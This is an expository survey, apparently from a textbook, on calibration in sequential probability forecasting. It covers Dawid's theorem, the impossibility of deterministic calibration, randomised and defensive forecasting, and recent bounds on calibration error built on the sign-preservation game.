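Dawid's theorem describes what the forecaster believes, which may not match the actual weather. Suppose a forecaster believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and starts by treating all chances as equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). But rain actually comes in spells, so that half of all days are rainy but 70% of the days after a rainy day are. The forecasts settle near 0.5 and pass a simple calibration check. On the days after rain, though, they still average about 0.5 while the frequency is 0.7, a lasting gap to which the forecaster's prior gave a probability of zero.

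### Why the theorem troubled Dawid

Dawid considered a forecaster who states a median for each day's highest temperature, a value the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to fall above or below. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, whether the temperature exceeds the median is a fair coin toss, independent of earlier days. Suppose it exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days, which would happen with fair coins less than once in a billion attempts. An outsider would conclude that the medians are too low and add a degree or two to them.

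A coherent forecaster can't make that correction. The recent warm days may well raise the next median, but the prior already determines by how much. The forecaster gives the temperature a probability of exactly one half of exceeding the new median, so the 80 misses give them no reason to move it further.

Some statisticians recommended recalibration, meaning that if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, the forecaster should say 20% instead. This makes sense for someone who answers a long list of unrelated questions at once, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and sees the score later. The score is new information, so it can justify a new probability. A daily forecaster already knows the record when saying 30%, so changing the forecast to 20% would give the same event two probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent.

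Dawid also accepted Cromwell's rule, which says that a forecaster should not give zero probability to anything that could seriously happen. Poor long-run calibration is clearly a serious possibility, yet a coherent forecaster must give it zero probability. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which its users modify or discard when its predictions clearly fail. He recognised that this is incoherent and may not improve their forecasts.

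The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, did not find the theorem unreasonable. The prior already specifies how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, including 80 misses in 100 days, so Kadane saw no reason to change anything afterwards. He noted that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit. But he added that no human could write down such a prior, since it would have to account for every future discovery in meteorology. A real forecaster therefore works with an approximation, and a bad record can be evidence that the approximation is poor. This supports Dawid's practical advice, even if Kadane is right about an ideal forecaster.

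### No deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid's conflict would disappear if some prior produced forecasts that were calibrated whatever happened. He considered the existence of such a prior "doubtful, although not impossible". In 1985, Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* ruled it out, and Dawid's comment on the note gave a simpler argument that applies to every deterministic forecaster, coherent or not.

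Because the forecaster is deterministic, the adversary can work out the whole sequence in advance. The adversary plays 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If a forecast p is below one half, each round with that forecast ends in 1 and adds 1 − p, which is more than one half, to the gap for p. If p is one half or more, each round ends in 0 and adds p, which is at least one half. Errors on rounds with the same forecast are all in the same direction and don't cancel, so the total calibration error after T rounds is at least T/2, or 500 in 1,000 rounds.

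A forecaster who gives the probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r events in n rounds starts at 0.5, so the adversary plays 0. The next forecast is 1/3, so the adversary plays 1. That brings the forecast back to 0.5, and the outcomes keep alternating. The event never happens when the forecast is 0.5 and always happens when it is lower. Another forecaster could predict this sequence perfectly by alternating between 0 and 1, but a different sequence would defeat that forecaster.

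This example also depends on separating forecasts that are nearly equal. From the ninth round on, every forecast lies between 0.45 and 0.5, and half of the outcomes are 1, so putting these forecasts in one bin would show almost no error. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) requires forecasts to match frequencies on every interval of values, so an observer can expose the failure by placing an edge exactly at one half. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, comments that the impossibility "could be discussed" and considers a weaker notion of calibration.

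Oakes's own construction uses random weather. If the forecast x is at most ½, it rains with probability x + ½, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. A forecast of 0.2 gives a 70% chance of rain, and a forecast of 0.8 gives a 20% chance. The probability of rain never equals the forecast. If the forecaster says 0.2 on infinitely many days, it rains on 70% of those days in the long run.

With Oakes's weather, the mismatch can be much smaller than with Dawid's rule. A forecaster who always says 0.51 faces a 49% chance of rain, a gap of only 0.02 per round. But Oakes's weather follows an ordinary probability model, so someone who knew the forecaster's method could state the correct probability of rain every day.

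Both arguments require an adversary who can work out the forecast. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can avoid this trap.

### How common failure is

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every deterministic forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, not just one. He also showed that uncountably many sequences each defeat every computable forecaster, meaning every forecaster whose method a computer program could carry out. Dawid replied that these sequences are still sparse, because each computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the whole set of them probability zero.

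Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, measures rarity by topology instead of probability. He uses a very weak requirement, which he calls high-low calibration. The forecaster's average error must tend to zero on the days with forecasts below one half, and likewise on the days with forecasts of one half or more. A group with finitely many days passes automatically. Belot proves that, for every deterministic forecaster, the sequences on which it meets even this requirement form a meagre set.

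Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible. A set of sequences is meagre if it is a union of countably many pieces, and for each piece, any finite start of a sequence can be extended to a longer finite start that no sequence in the piece has. Topologists call a property typical if it holds for every sequence outside some meagre set.

The proof uses a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite strings of 0s and 1s. Player 1 wins if the forecaster is high-low calibrated on the resulting sequence, and Player 2 wins otherwise. If Player 2 can always win, the set of calibrated sequences is meagre.

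Player 2 wins by copying Dawid's adversary on each turn until the average error is at least 0.25 above or below zero, either on days with low forecasts or on days with high forecasts. For example, suppose the errors have averaged zero over 1,000 days with low forecasts. If the event then happens on each of the next 1,000 such days, the average error exceeds 0.25. Player 1 can bring the averages back toward zero, but Player 2 pushes one of them away again on the next turn. At least one average is therefore off by at least 0.25 infinitely often, so it does not converge to zero.

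Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, a typical sequence makes all of them fail. Belot argues that this undermines the idea that rationality requires a Bayesian outlook, because a Bayesian forecaster must be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical. He sees no special problem for statisticians who use Bayesian methods only as practical tools.

How much this matters depends on whether a forecaster should expect "typical" sequences. *Pride and Probability* stresses that Belot's notion of typicality is topological, not probabilistic, and the two kinds can disagree completely. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated with probability one, but the sequences on which that forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set.

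The same game also shows that the frequency of 1s never settles in a typical sequence. Player 2 can add enough 0s on one turn to bring the frequency below 1%, and enough 1s on the next to raise it above 99%. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* therefore calls the topological standard self-defeating, because meeting it requires extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. Someone who expected typical sequences would have to be sure, before seeing any weather, that the proportion of rainy days would never stabilise.

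## How a randomised forecaster can stay calibrated on every sequence

Dawid's adversary defeats a deterministic forecaster by working out each forecast and choosing the outcome farther from it. A randomised forecaster draws each forecast at random, and in the usual model the adversary must choose the outcome before the draw. The adversary can then work out only the probability of each possible forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that, for any tolerance above zero, some randomised forecaster keeps its expected calibration error per round below that tolerance on every sequence, if the game lasts long enough.

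Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journal editors repeatedly rejected the paper without sending it to referees, on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

### Hart's minimax proof

Sergiu Hart, a game theorist, found a short proof in 1995. It starts from an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the odds behind any random choices it makes. After each history of play, this forecaster can calculate the probability that the next outcome is 1 and state it. Its forecasts will then be well calibrated, apart from luck. The real forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, but a theorem about two-player games shows that it doesn't need to.

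The theorem applies to finite games, so Hart restricts each forecast to one of N values: 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2N). With N = 100 these are 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995. The game lasts T rounds, and the forecaster's penalty at the end is its calibration error.

The forecaster who knows the strategy states the value nearest to p. Its calibration error then has two sources:

- **Rounding.** The stated value differs from p by at most 1/(2N), so rounding adds at most T/(2N) over the whole game.
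- **Chance.** The outcome differs from p by an amount whose expected value is zero and whose variance is at most 1/4. As in Dawid's theorem, these differences are uncorrelated across rounds, so their variances add. If the forecaster expects to state a value n times, the expected size of the total chance error at that value is at most √n/2. The sum over all N values is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, T/N times each, which gives N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT).

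The expected calibration error is therefore at most

T/(2N) + ½√(NT).

With T = 1,000,000 and N = 100, rounding adds at most 5,000 to the calibration error. If the forecaster uses the values equally often, each comes up about 10,000 times and has an expected chance error of at most 50, so chance adds at most 100 × 50 = 5,000. The expected total is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

A finer grid reduces the rounding error, but it leaves fewer rounds at each value for luck to average out. The two terms are equal when N is the cube root of T, and the bound is then T^(2/3):

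| Rounds T | Grid values N | Bound on total error | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Hart points out that a forecaster who rounds in this way can't do better than order T^(2/3). If the adversary picks a new p at random from the whole interval in each round, the forecaster uses all the values about equally often, and the chance error is of that order. The next section covers forecasters that do slightly better by other means.

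The remaining step uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes a move after every possible history, and a mixed strategy is a lottery over such plans. By the theorem, if the forecaster has a reply to each mixed strategy of the adversary that keeps the expected penalty at or below some number v, then it has a single mixed strategy that does so against every adversary.

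Hart remarks that this looks like a logical mistake, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. The theorem holds only because the players may randomise and the game is finite. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the coins match. That player can always win by knowing the other's choice, but neither heads nor tails wins against both choices. Tossing the coin wins half the time against any opponent, and no strategy does better against an opponent who tosses. The theorem fails in the infinite game where two players compete to name the higher whole number. A player who knows the opponent's lottery over numbers can name one that is almost certain to be higher, but no lottery does well against every opponent.

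In the calibration game, a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy can keep the expected error at or below T/(2N) + ½√(NT). By the minimax theorem, some mixed strategy achieves the same bound without that knowledge. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before round 1. Because both players remember everything that has happened, a theorem by Harold Kuhn lets the forecaster make a separate random choice in each round instead.

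The proof shows that a calibrated forecaster exists but gives no practical way to find one. Even with ten grid values and ten rounds, there are 20⁹ (about 500 billion) possible histories before the last round, and the forecaster needs a lottery for each.

### Forecast hedging: a procedure that uses only the past record

Foster and Hart give a procedure that someone could carry out with pencil and paper. The forecaster states one of the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each value it keeps track of the past error, which is the observed frequency of 1s minus the value itself, or zero if it has never stated the value. In each round:

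1. If some value has a past error of zero, the forecaster states it.
2. Otherwise it finds two adjacent values where the lower one has been too low and the upper one too high. Such a pair always exists, because the past error at 0 can only be positive and the past error at 1 can only be negative, so the sign must change from positive to negative somewhere in between.
3. It draws one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their past errors.

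Suppose the forecaster has said 0.3 on 50 rounds, 20 of which ended in a 1, and 0.4 on 40 rounds, 14 of which ended in a 1. The frequencies are 0.4 and 0.35, so the past errors (frequency minus forecast) are +0.1 and −0.05. On the next round, the forecaster says 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3.

To see why the errors stay small, let X be the sum, over all values, of the number of times the forecaster has stated the value multiplied by its squared past error. This is T times the calibration score K. Stating a value once more changes X by

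2 × past error × new error − (past error)² + a remainder,

where the new error is the outcome minus the forecast. The remainder is at most 1/n when the forecaster states a value for the nth time. The adversary can influence the first term, which takes these values in the example:

| Forecast drawn | Probability | First term if the outcome is 1 | First term if the outcome is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
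| 0.4 | 2/3 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Expected value | | +0.0067 | +0.0067 |

The expected value is the same for both outcomes, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to the first row and subtracts 0.1 from the second, and these changes cancel when weighted by the forecaster's probabilities.

In general, the expected value of the first term is the spacing 1/N times the average size z of the two past errors. The second term subtracts at least z² on average. Since z/N − z² is never more than 1/(4N²), X grows by at most that much per round in expectation, apart from the remainders. For each value the remainders add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically. Dividing by T gives

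expected K ≤ 1/(4N²) + (N + 1)(1 + ln(T/(N + 1)))/T.

The average calibration error per round is at most the square root of K, so in the long run it is at most 1/(2N). Foster and Hart note that no forecaster restricted to this grid can guarantee less, because the event may have probability 1/(2N) in every round, halfway between the two lowest grid values.

For a million rounds and a spacing of 0.025, the bound on the total error is about 24,700. That is more than the bound of 10,000 from the minimax proof, but the forecaster only has to store two counts for each of 41 values.

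The procedure uses no information about the weather, and its random draws tend to offset old errors with new ones. Foster and Hart therefore consider "forecasting" a misnomer. In lecture slides, Hart (2015) prefers "back-casting" and adds the nickname "Politicians' Lemma". A later section discusses what we can infer about a forecaster's knowledge from a calibrated record, given that this procedure can produce one.

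### Calibration from internal regret and from Blackwell's theorem

The forecaster without internal regret described earlier can also achieve calibration if its options are the grid values and its loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose it stated 0.3 on n rounds and the event happened on 40% of them. If it had stated 0.4 on all those rounds, its total loss would have been lower by exactly n × 0.1², which is also what the forecasts of 0.3 contribute to T times the calibration score. Because the forecaster has no internal regret, no such replacement would have reduced its loss by much, so the calibration score must be low, apart from the effect of rounding frequencies to the grid.

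In the ten-round example comparing the three kinds of regret, the swap regret was 1.60, and the calibration score times the number of rounds is also 1.60.

This argument, combined with Blum and Mansour's general bound on swap regret, gives a total calibration error of order T^(4/5), ignoring logarithms. This bound is weaker than T^(2/3) but still grows more slowly than T.

Blackwell's theorem concerns repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers. One player wants the average payoff to approach a convex target set. Whenever the average lies outside the set, the player draws a boundary through the nearest point in the set, at right angles to the line joining that point to the average. If the player can always choose an action at random in a way that puts the expected payoff on the target's side of this boundary, whatever the opponent does, then doing so makes the average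 approach the set.

In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and has the forecaster state their midpoints. The list contains two numbers for each interval, which measure how far the observed frequency lies below the interval and how far above it, each weighted by the share of rounds with that forecast. The target set consists of the lists with no positive entry, where every frequency lies inside its interval. To meet Blackwell's condition, the forecaster randomises between two adjacent midpoints, where the observed frequency is above the interval for the lower midpoint and below the interval for the higher one. Foster adds that this is almost the same as the first algorithm he and Vohra found in 1991, whose proof was very long.

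### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) tests forecasts by betting against them. It adds a third player, Skeptic, who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at the odds implied by the forecasts. If Skeptic stakes S on the event and the forecast is p, the bet gains S(1 − p) if the event happens and loses Sp if it doesn't. A negative S is a bet against the event. If Skeptic's capital grows to many times its starting value, the forecasts fit the outcomes poorly.

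Skeptic can test calibration by remembering past errors. If forecasts near 0.3 have been too low, Skeptic bets on the event the next time the forecast is near 0.3.

Before each forecast, Skeptic announces the stake S(p) it would place at every possible forecast p. If S is continuous, the forecaster can stop Skeptic from ever making money. It forecasts a value of p where the stake is zero, if there is one. Otherwise the stake has the same sign everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. The forecaster then says 1 if the stake is always positive and 0 if it is always negative, so Skeptic's bet can't win. The forecaster never randomises, and the adversary may see each forecast before choosing the outcome.

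The forecasts depend on what Skeptic tests. If Skeptic checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the forecaster can repeat the previous outcome. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, notes that this keeps the sum of the forecasts closer to the sum of the outcomes than the true probabilities would.

For calibration, Vovk and colleagues derive a more useful rule called K29. The stake at p is the sum of all past errors, each weighted by how close the past forecast was to p. The forecaster finds the p where the stake is zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. In a simulation, the first 1,000 outcomes were fair coin tosses, and K29's forecasts nearly matched the running frequency of 1s. The next 1,000 outcomes were all 0s, and the forecasts fell fairly quickly. The 1,000 after that were all 1s, and the forecasts rose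 again but lingered around 0.5 on the way.

The restriction to continuous stakes is essential. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) describes a Skeptic who bets on the event when the forecast is below 0.5 and against it otherwise, each time staking just enough to double its capital if it wins. If the adversary plays Dawid's strategy, Skeptic wins every bet, and its capital grows more than 1,000-fold in ten rounds.

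Vovk and Shafer also show that a forecaster who randomises can prevent any betting strategy fixed in advance from making large gains, whether or not the strategy is continuous. Their proof again uses the minimax theorem. The result covers more than calibration, because a bettor can also exploit forecasts whose average error shrinks at the wrong rate.

### The objection that the draw must stay hidden

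A critic can object that the randomised forecaster succeeds only because the rules hide its draw from the adversary. If the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome, Dawid's strategy works again. Similarly, tossing the coin in matching pennies is a good strategy only if the opponent must choose before seeing how it lands.

The objection matters because people usually publish forecasts before the event, and readers such as traders and drivers may react to the exact number.

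Foster's procedure needs very little randomness. It chooses between two neighbouring values, so the draw "only hides the last digit of the forecast". With a spacing of 0.01, it does no harm if everyone knows that the forecast will be 0.34 or 0.35. But someone who sees the last digit can ruin the forecaster's calibration. If forecasts of 0.34 have been too low and forecasts of 0.35 too high, they can increase both errors by making the event happen after a forecast of 0.34 and preventing it after 0.35.

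The critic is therefore right that the forecaster needs some secrecy, but the adversary can exploit the random draw only by responding differently to 0.34 and 0.35. If the measure of calibration treats these two forecasts almost alike, the forecaster does not need to hide the draw.

### Smooth and continuous calibration

Smooth calibration error assigns each round a weight f(p) between 0 and 1 that depends on the forecast p. The weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves, so 0.5 and 0.501 receive almost the same weight. For a given f, the weighted errors add up to

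Σ f(p) × (outcome − p).

The smooth calibration error is the largest absolute value of this sum over all permitted functions f. It is never larger than the ordinary calibration error, which allows separate weights and signs for each forecast value.

In the ten-round record used earlier, the rounds with a forecast of 0.5 had one more 1 than the forecasts implied, and the rounds with a forecast of 0.9 had 0.8 fewer. The function that gives the largest sum has weight 1 at 0.5, so its weight at 0.9 can be no lower than 0.6. The smooth calibration error is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, compared with an ordinary calibration error of 1.8. Adding a different tiny amount to each forecast would raise the ordinary error to about 4.5 but leave the smooth error close to 0.52.

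In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) achieved a criterion of this kind, which they call weak calibration, without randomising. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart guarantee smooth calibration with a deterministic method that needs to remember only a limited number of past rounds.

Foster and Hart later proposed continuous calibration, which implies both. It divides each forecast among several bins, in shares that add up to 1 and change continuously with the forecast. With bins centred on 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a forecast of 0.34 might count 60% towards the 0.3 bin and 40% towards the 0.4 bin. The gap in a bin is the sum of the forecast errors, each multiplied by that forecast's share in the bin. A forecaster is continuously calibrated if the total of the absolute gaps, divided by T, tends to zero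 on every sequence and for every such way of dividing the forecasts.

For a finite set of bins, hedging achieves this without a lottery. Let S(p) be the average of the current gaps, weighted by the shares that a forecast of p would have in each bin. This is a continuous function, so the forecaster can choose p as in defensive forecasting: where S(p) is zero, or at 1 or 0 if S is always positive or always negative. The new round then changes the sum of the squared gaps by

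2 × S(p) × (outcome − p) + (a term of at most 1).

The product is never positive, so after T rounds the sum of the squared gaps is at most T. With B bins, the sum of the absolute gaps is then at most √(BT). For 11 bins and a million rounds, this bound is about 3,300, or 0.0033 per round.

This bound doesn't involve any expected values, and it holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before acting, because an adversary who knows the forecaster's algorithm can compute a deterministic forecast in advance.

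Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting keeps the smooth calibration error to order √T. They simplify a procedure by Kakade and Foster to turn such forecasts into ordinarily calibrated ones, rounding each at random to a neighbouring grid value. On a grid with a spacing of 0.05, for example, 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. With a suitable grid, the calibration error is again of order T^(2/3), and only the rounding needs randomness.

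Vovk and colleagues find that defensive forecasts inevitably approach 0.5 against Dawid's adversary. The misses still follow the usual pattern, though the forecasts are so close together that a reader who sees only a limited number of digits could not detect it. But each forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points, so deterministic forecasts can stay smoothly calibrated against an adversary without being very useful.

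Continuously calibrated forecasts are more useful when readers react gradually. Suppose a navigation service states a probability p of a jam, and drivers respond so that the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.5p. The stated and actual probabilities agree only at p = 0.6. If the service kept stating 0.3, jams would occur 75% of the time and it would be badly calibrated. A continuously calibrated service must therefore state probabilities close to 0.6 on almost all days. Foster and Hart use the same reasoning for games in which all the players see a public forecast of everyone's behaviour and choose nearly best responses to it. Play is then close to a Nash equilibrium in almost all rounds, meaning that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

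This result also suggests that deterministic calibration is hard to compute when there are more than two outcomes, because the forecaster can no longer find a zero by halving an interval and has to solve a harder fixed-point problem. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that an efficient algorithm with a low rate of weak calibration error would also give an efficient method for finding approximate Nash equilibria, and they think such a method is unlikely to exist. According to Foster and Hart, ordinary calibration with a lottery avoids this difficulty because each round requires only a minimax calculation, which can be done efficiently.

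### Interval forecasts

Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary definition of calibration but let the forecaster state a narrow interval, such as 0.3 to 0.4, instead of a single probability. The endpoint closer to the outcome then counts as the forecast, so the upper one is used if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't.

In the hedging example, the forecasts of 0.3 were followed by 5 more 1s than they implied, and the forecasts of 0.4 by 2 fewer. A forecaster who states the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces one of these gaps whatever happens. If the outcome is 1, it counts towards 0.4 and reduces that gap from 2 to 1.4. If the outcome is 0, it counts towards 0.3 and reduces that gap from 5 to 4.7. The forecaster doesn't need to randomise, and the adversary gains nothing from seeing the interval before choosing the outcome.

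Interval forecasts also make the errors shrink faster. Gupta and Ramdas fix a tolerance in advance and measure how far the average calibration error exceeds it. With interval forecasts, this excess after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T. They prove that no forecaster who randomises over single probabilities can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√T. If the constants were the same, the excess after 10,000 rounds would be 0.0001 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second.

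Under this scoring, a forecaster who could always state the interval from 0 to 1 would never make an error, so Gupta and Ramdas limit the width of the interval to twice the tolerance. They compare the endpoints to slightly different prices for buying and selling the same bet, and argue that "30%, give or take 1%" is almost as useful to a listener as "30%".

Still, this record differs from an ordinary calibration record because the group a round is counted in depends partly on its outcome. The 1s counted at 0.3 come from rounds in which 0.3 was the upper endpoint, and the 0s come from rounds in which it was the lower one. A listener therefore can't tell beforehand which of the two probabilities will count.

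## How much error each guarantee must allow

Exponential weights keeps external regret to order √T, while Hart's calibrated forecaster has a total calibration error of order T^(2/3). To tell whether calibration must allow more error, theorists look for two kinds of bound. An upper bound is a total error that some forecaster can guarantee not to exceed against any adversary, and a lower bound is one that some adversary can force on every forecaster.

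The table gives the best known bounds and their values for a million rounds. It omits constant factors, and the last row also omits logarithmic factors, so the values are useful for comparing rates but not for predicting a forecaster's exact error.

| Total error over T rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| External regret (absolute loss) | √T = 1,000 | √T = 1,000 |
| Smooth calibration error | √T = 1,000 | √T = 1,000 |
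| Calibration distance | √T = 1,000 | √T = 1,000 |
| Calibration error | T^0.54389 ≈ 1,830 | T^0.662942288 ≈ 9,500 |
| Multicalibration error | T^(2/3) = 10,000 | T^(2/3) = 10,000 |

Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups of rounds at once. The two bounds still differ only for ordinary calibration error.

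### Why coin flips give only √T

The simplest adversary tosses a fair coin in each of T rounds. The forecaster's best reply is to say 0.5 every time, which puts all the outcomes in one group. The calibration error is then the absolute difference between the number of 1s and T/2, which averages about 0.4√T, or 400 for a million rounds.

An adversary can try to force more error by using many different coins, but Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, show how a forecaster can avoid that error. Suppose the adversary splits a million rounds into 100 blocks of 10,000. Its coin lands on 1 with probability 0.01 in the first block, 0.02 in the second, and so on up to 1. If the forecaster states the true probability in each block, its chance error averages about 31 per block, or 3,100 in total, because errors at different forecast values don't offset each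 other. If it instead says 0.505 in every round, all the outcomes fall in one group again, and its expected error is about 330.

A forecaster can also cover up old errors. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin for 1,000 rounds, then plays 1,000 ones, then 1,000 zeros. The forecaster says 0.5 during the coin tosses, but only 480 of them come up 1, which is 20 fewer than forecast. If it keeps saying 0.5 for the first 40 of the certain ones, it makes up the shortfall, and it can then forecast the remaining rounds perfectly. Had the coin tosses produced too many ones, it could have done the same during the zeros. Its total calibration error is zero, even though it deliberately gave bad forecasts for 40 rounds.

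Qiao and Valiant counter both tricks. The first countermeasure is early stopping. If the calibration error ever reaches 400, at least 200 of it comes from forecasts that were too low, or at least 200 comes from forecasts that were too high. If they were too low, the adversary plays 1 in every remaining round. Further 1s can't reduce the error from forecasts that were too low, so at least 200 remains at the end. If the forecasts were too high, the adversary plays 0 instead. This defeats the forecaster who always says 0.505, because after 250,000 rounds only 13% of the outcomes have been 1s and its error is already about 94,000.

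The second countermeasure, sidestepping, stops cover-ups. The adversary tosses a fair coin for a while, then checks whether forecasts of 0.5 have been too low or too high. If they have been too low, it switches to a coin with probability 3/4, so that forecasting 0.5 again would widen the gap. If they have been too high, it switches to 1/4. It continues in the same way, each time moving to a probability halfway into the remaining range.

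The range halves with each switch, so after about 20 switches in a million rounds it is narrower than one millionth. The forecaster then loses almost nothing by stating one value for all the remaining rounds. An adversary that never lets the forecaster repair an error therefore gives a lower bound that grows only slightly faster than √T. To get a stronger bound, the adversary has to allow some repairs so that it can use more coins.

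### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduce this trade-off to a game played on a row of initially empty cells. In each round, one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, writes + or − in it. The new sign erases every − to its left and every + to its right. The pointer may stop the game at any time and tries to maximize the number of signs left on the board, which the labeler tries to minimize.

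Each cell stands for a coin, with higher probabilities further to the right, and each round stands for a block of tosses. A + means the block produced more 1s than the forecasts implied, and a − means it produced fewer. If a later coin has a lower probability, the forecaster can repair a + error by repeating the old forecast, so a new sign erases the + signs to its right. Likewise, a new sign erases the − signs to its left.

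On a board of seven cells, a pointer who moves from left to right does badly. The labeler writes − every time, each new sign erases the one before it, and only one sign is left at the end. The pointer does better by halving the board:

| Round | Pointer picks | Labeler writes | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 4 | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | cell 6 | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | cell 5 | − | · · · + − − · |

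After the + in cell 4, the pointer plays only to the right of that cell, where new signs can't erase the +. After the − in cell 6, it plays only to the left of cell 6. All three signs survive whatever the labeler writes. The pointer then stops, because a fourth move in cell 7 would erase both minuses and one in cells 1 to 3 would erase the plus.

Halving preserves only 8 signs on 255 cells and 16 on 65,535, too few for a large calibration error. Qiao and Valiant therefore nest games inside one another. For example, a board of 65,025 cells can be divided into 255 blocks of 255 cells. The pointer chooses blocks by halving and plays a full eight-round game inside each block it reaches. It then chooses later blocks so that the more common sign in that block survives. At least four signs survive in each of the first seven blocks and all eight survive in the last, for a total of at least 36. Each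 further level of nesting multiplies the number of cells by 255 and the number of surviving signs by at least 4.5. The number of survivors therefore grows roughly as the board size to the power 0.27, whereas halving alone gives only logarithmic growth.

The calibration adversary plays as the pointer and reads the labeler's signs off the forecaster's actual errors. In each block the forecaster has two options:

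- **State values close to the true probability.** If there are s blocks, chance then produces an error of order √(T/s) in each of them, and the errors that match surviving signs remain at the end.
- **State values that belong to other cells.** On a board of k cells, each such forecast is off by at least order 1/k on average. The errors build up until the adversary can use early stopping.

The adversary chooses the board size at which the forecaster's two options lead to about the same error. This gives a lower bound of T^0.528 on the error over T rounds, or about 1,470 for a million rounds.

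This adversary is adaptive because it needs to see the forecaster's errors. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) raised the lower bound to T^0.54389 in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, using an oblivious adversary, which fixes all the outcomes in advance. Their pointer moves at random instead of responding to the labeler's signs. On a board of three cells, for example, it could pick the middle cell and then toss a coin to choose an end. Whatever sign the labeler writes in the middle then survives with probability one half. On larger boards, a similar scheme gives every sign at least a known chance of surviving.

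### How a new version of the game lowered the upper bound

Dagan and colleagues also used the game to find better forecasters. In their version, the pointer may return to a cell once it is empty again, and the labeler chooses which of the erasable signs to erase. Suppose there are n cells and n rounds. If the pointer could always keep a fixed fraction of n signs, an adversary could force a calibration error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the labeler can limit the number of remaining signs to order n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, a forecaster can guarantee an error of order T^(2/3−ε/18).

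To see how a labeler helps a forecaster, recall that in Hart's minimax proof the forecaster may act as if it knew the true probability e of the next outcome, which it rounds to the nearest grid value. The new forecaster instead does one of two things:

1. It repairs an old error if it can. Suppose e is 0.34, and forecasts of 0.4 have seen five more 1s than they implied. By saying 0.4 again, the forecaster reduces that gap by 0.06 on average.
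2. If it finds nothing to repair, it states a value slightly below or slightly above e on purpose. A low forecast leads to too many 1s, which corresponds to a +, and a high forecast corresponds to a −. The labeler's strategy determines which of the two it states.

The forecaster therefore controls the direction of its errors, and it picks directions that the adversary's later probabilities will probably let it repair.

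Simple labeling strategies fail. If the labeler always writes +, for example, the pointer can move from left to right and every sign survives. Dagan and colleagues construct a labeler that divides the board into halves, divides each half again, and so on down to single cells. A sign in the left half erases pluses in the right half, and a sign in the right half erases minuses in the left half. If the pointer keeps switching between halves, it erases many of its own signs. If it fills the left half and then moves to the right half for good, it erases the minuses on the left but keeps the pluses. The labeler therefore favours − in the right half, so fewer pluses build up there, and the extra minuses only replace those the pointer has already lost. The labeler can't know when the pointer has moved for good, so it guesses, and starts again with a larger guess when it is wrong.

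Either way, the labeler removes a constant fraction of the signs each time the scale doubles, and these reductions compound. If it removed 1% at every doubling, on the order of n^0.9855 signs would survive instead of n. This proves that some ε above zero exists, which is enough to beat T^(2/3), but Dagan and colleagues did not calculate its size.

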